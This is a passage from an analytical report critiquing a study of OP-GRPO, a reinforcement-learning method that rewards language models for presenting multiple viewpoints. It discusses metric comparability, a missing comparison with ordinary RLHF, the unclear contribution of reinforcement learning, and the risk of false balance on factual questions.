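Fu and colleagues argue that the original question often favours a one-sided answer, which would be unfair to a model trained to present many views. They describe the new version as an adjusted setting, not a replacement. The new version is a reasonable way to measure whether a view is present. But its scores aren't comparable with the 0.35 to 0.41 that earlier models got from human ratings, and they can't show that readers would feel well represented.

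Readers may like an answer less when it lists more views, so their reactions matter. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* objects to counting viewpoints, and that objection applies more directly to OP-GRPO's coverage term than to the original OvertonScore. Nobody has repeated the study's approval test with answers from OP-GRPO.

### The missing comparison with ordinary RLHF

OP-GRPO uses reinforcement learning but has no reward model fitted to people's choices between answers, though Fu and colleagues describe it as RLHF. For this report, the most relevant comparison would be between two copies of the same model trained on the same situations, one with the coverage reward and the other with a reward model fitted to pooled human votes. People with different opinions would rate answers of similar length from both.

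Without that comparison, the experiment shows that OP-GRPO improves coverage over prompting an existing assistant, but not what a developer would gain or lose by using it in place of majority-preference training. Sorensen and colleagues suggest in *Position* that ordinary RLHF may already encourage Overton answers to the extent that users prefer them. If so, the second copy might also learn to present several views, and the benefit of rewarding coverage directly would be smaller.

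It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Before that stage, the model had been trained to imitate 16,000 answers in the desired form, and Fu and colleagues did not report results for a model with supervised tuning alone. However, the summaries' coverage kept rising during reinforcement learning while their length stayed stable, which is evidence that the reward contributed something.

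The experiments did not test general abilities such as mathematics, coding or factual recall, or whether the trained model can still give a single answer when a question has only one. Presenting several perspectives is useful on a moral dilemma, but it would create false balance if the model also did this when asked about a drug dose or a historical date.
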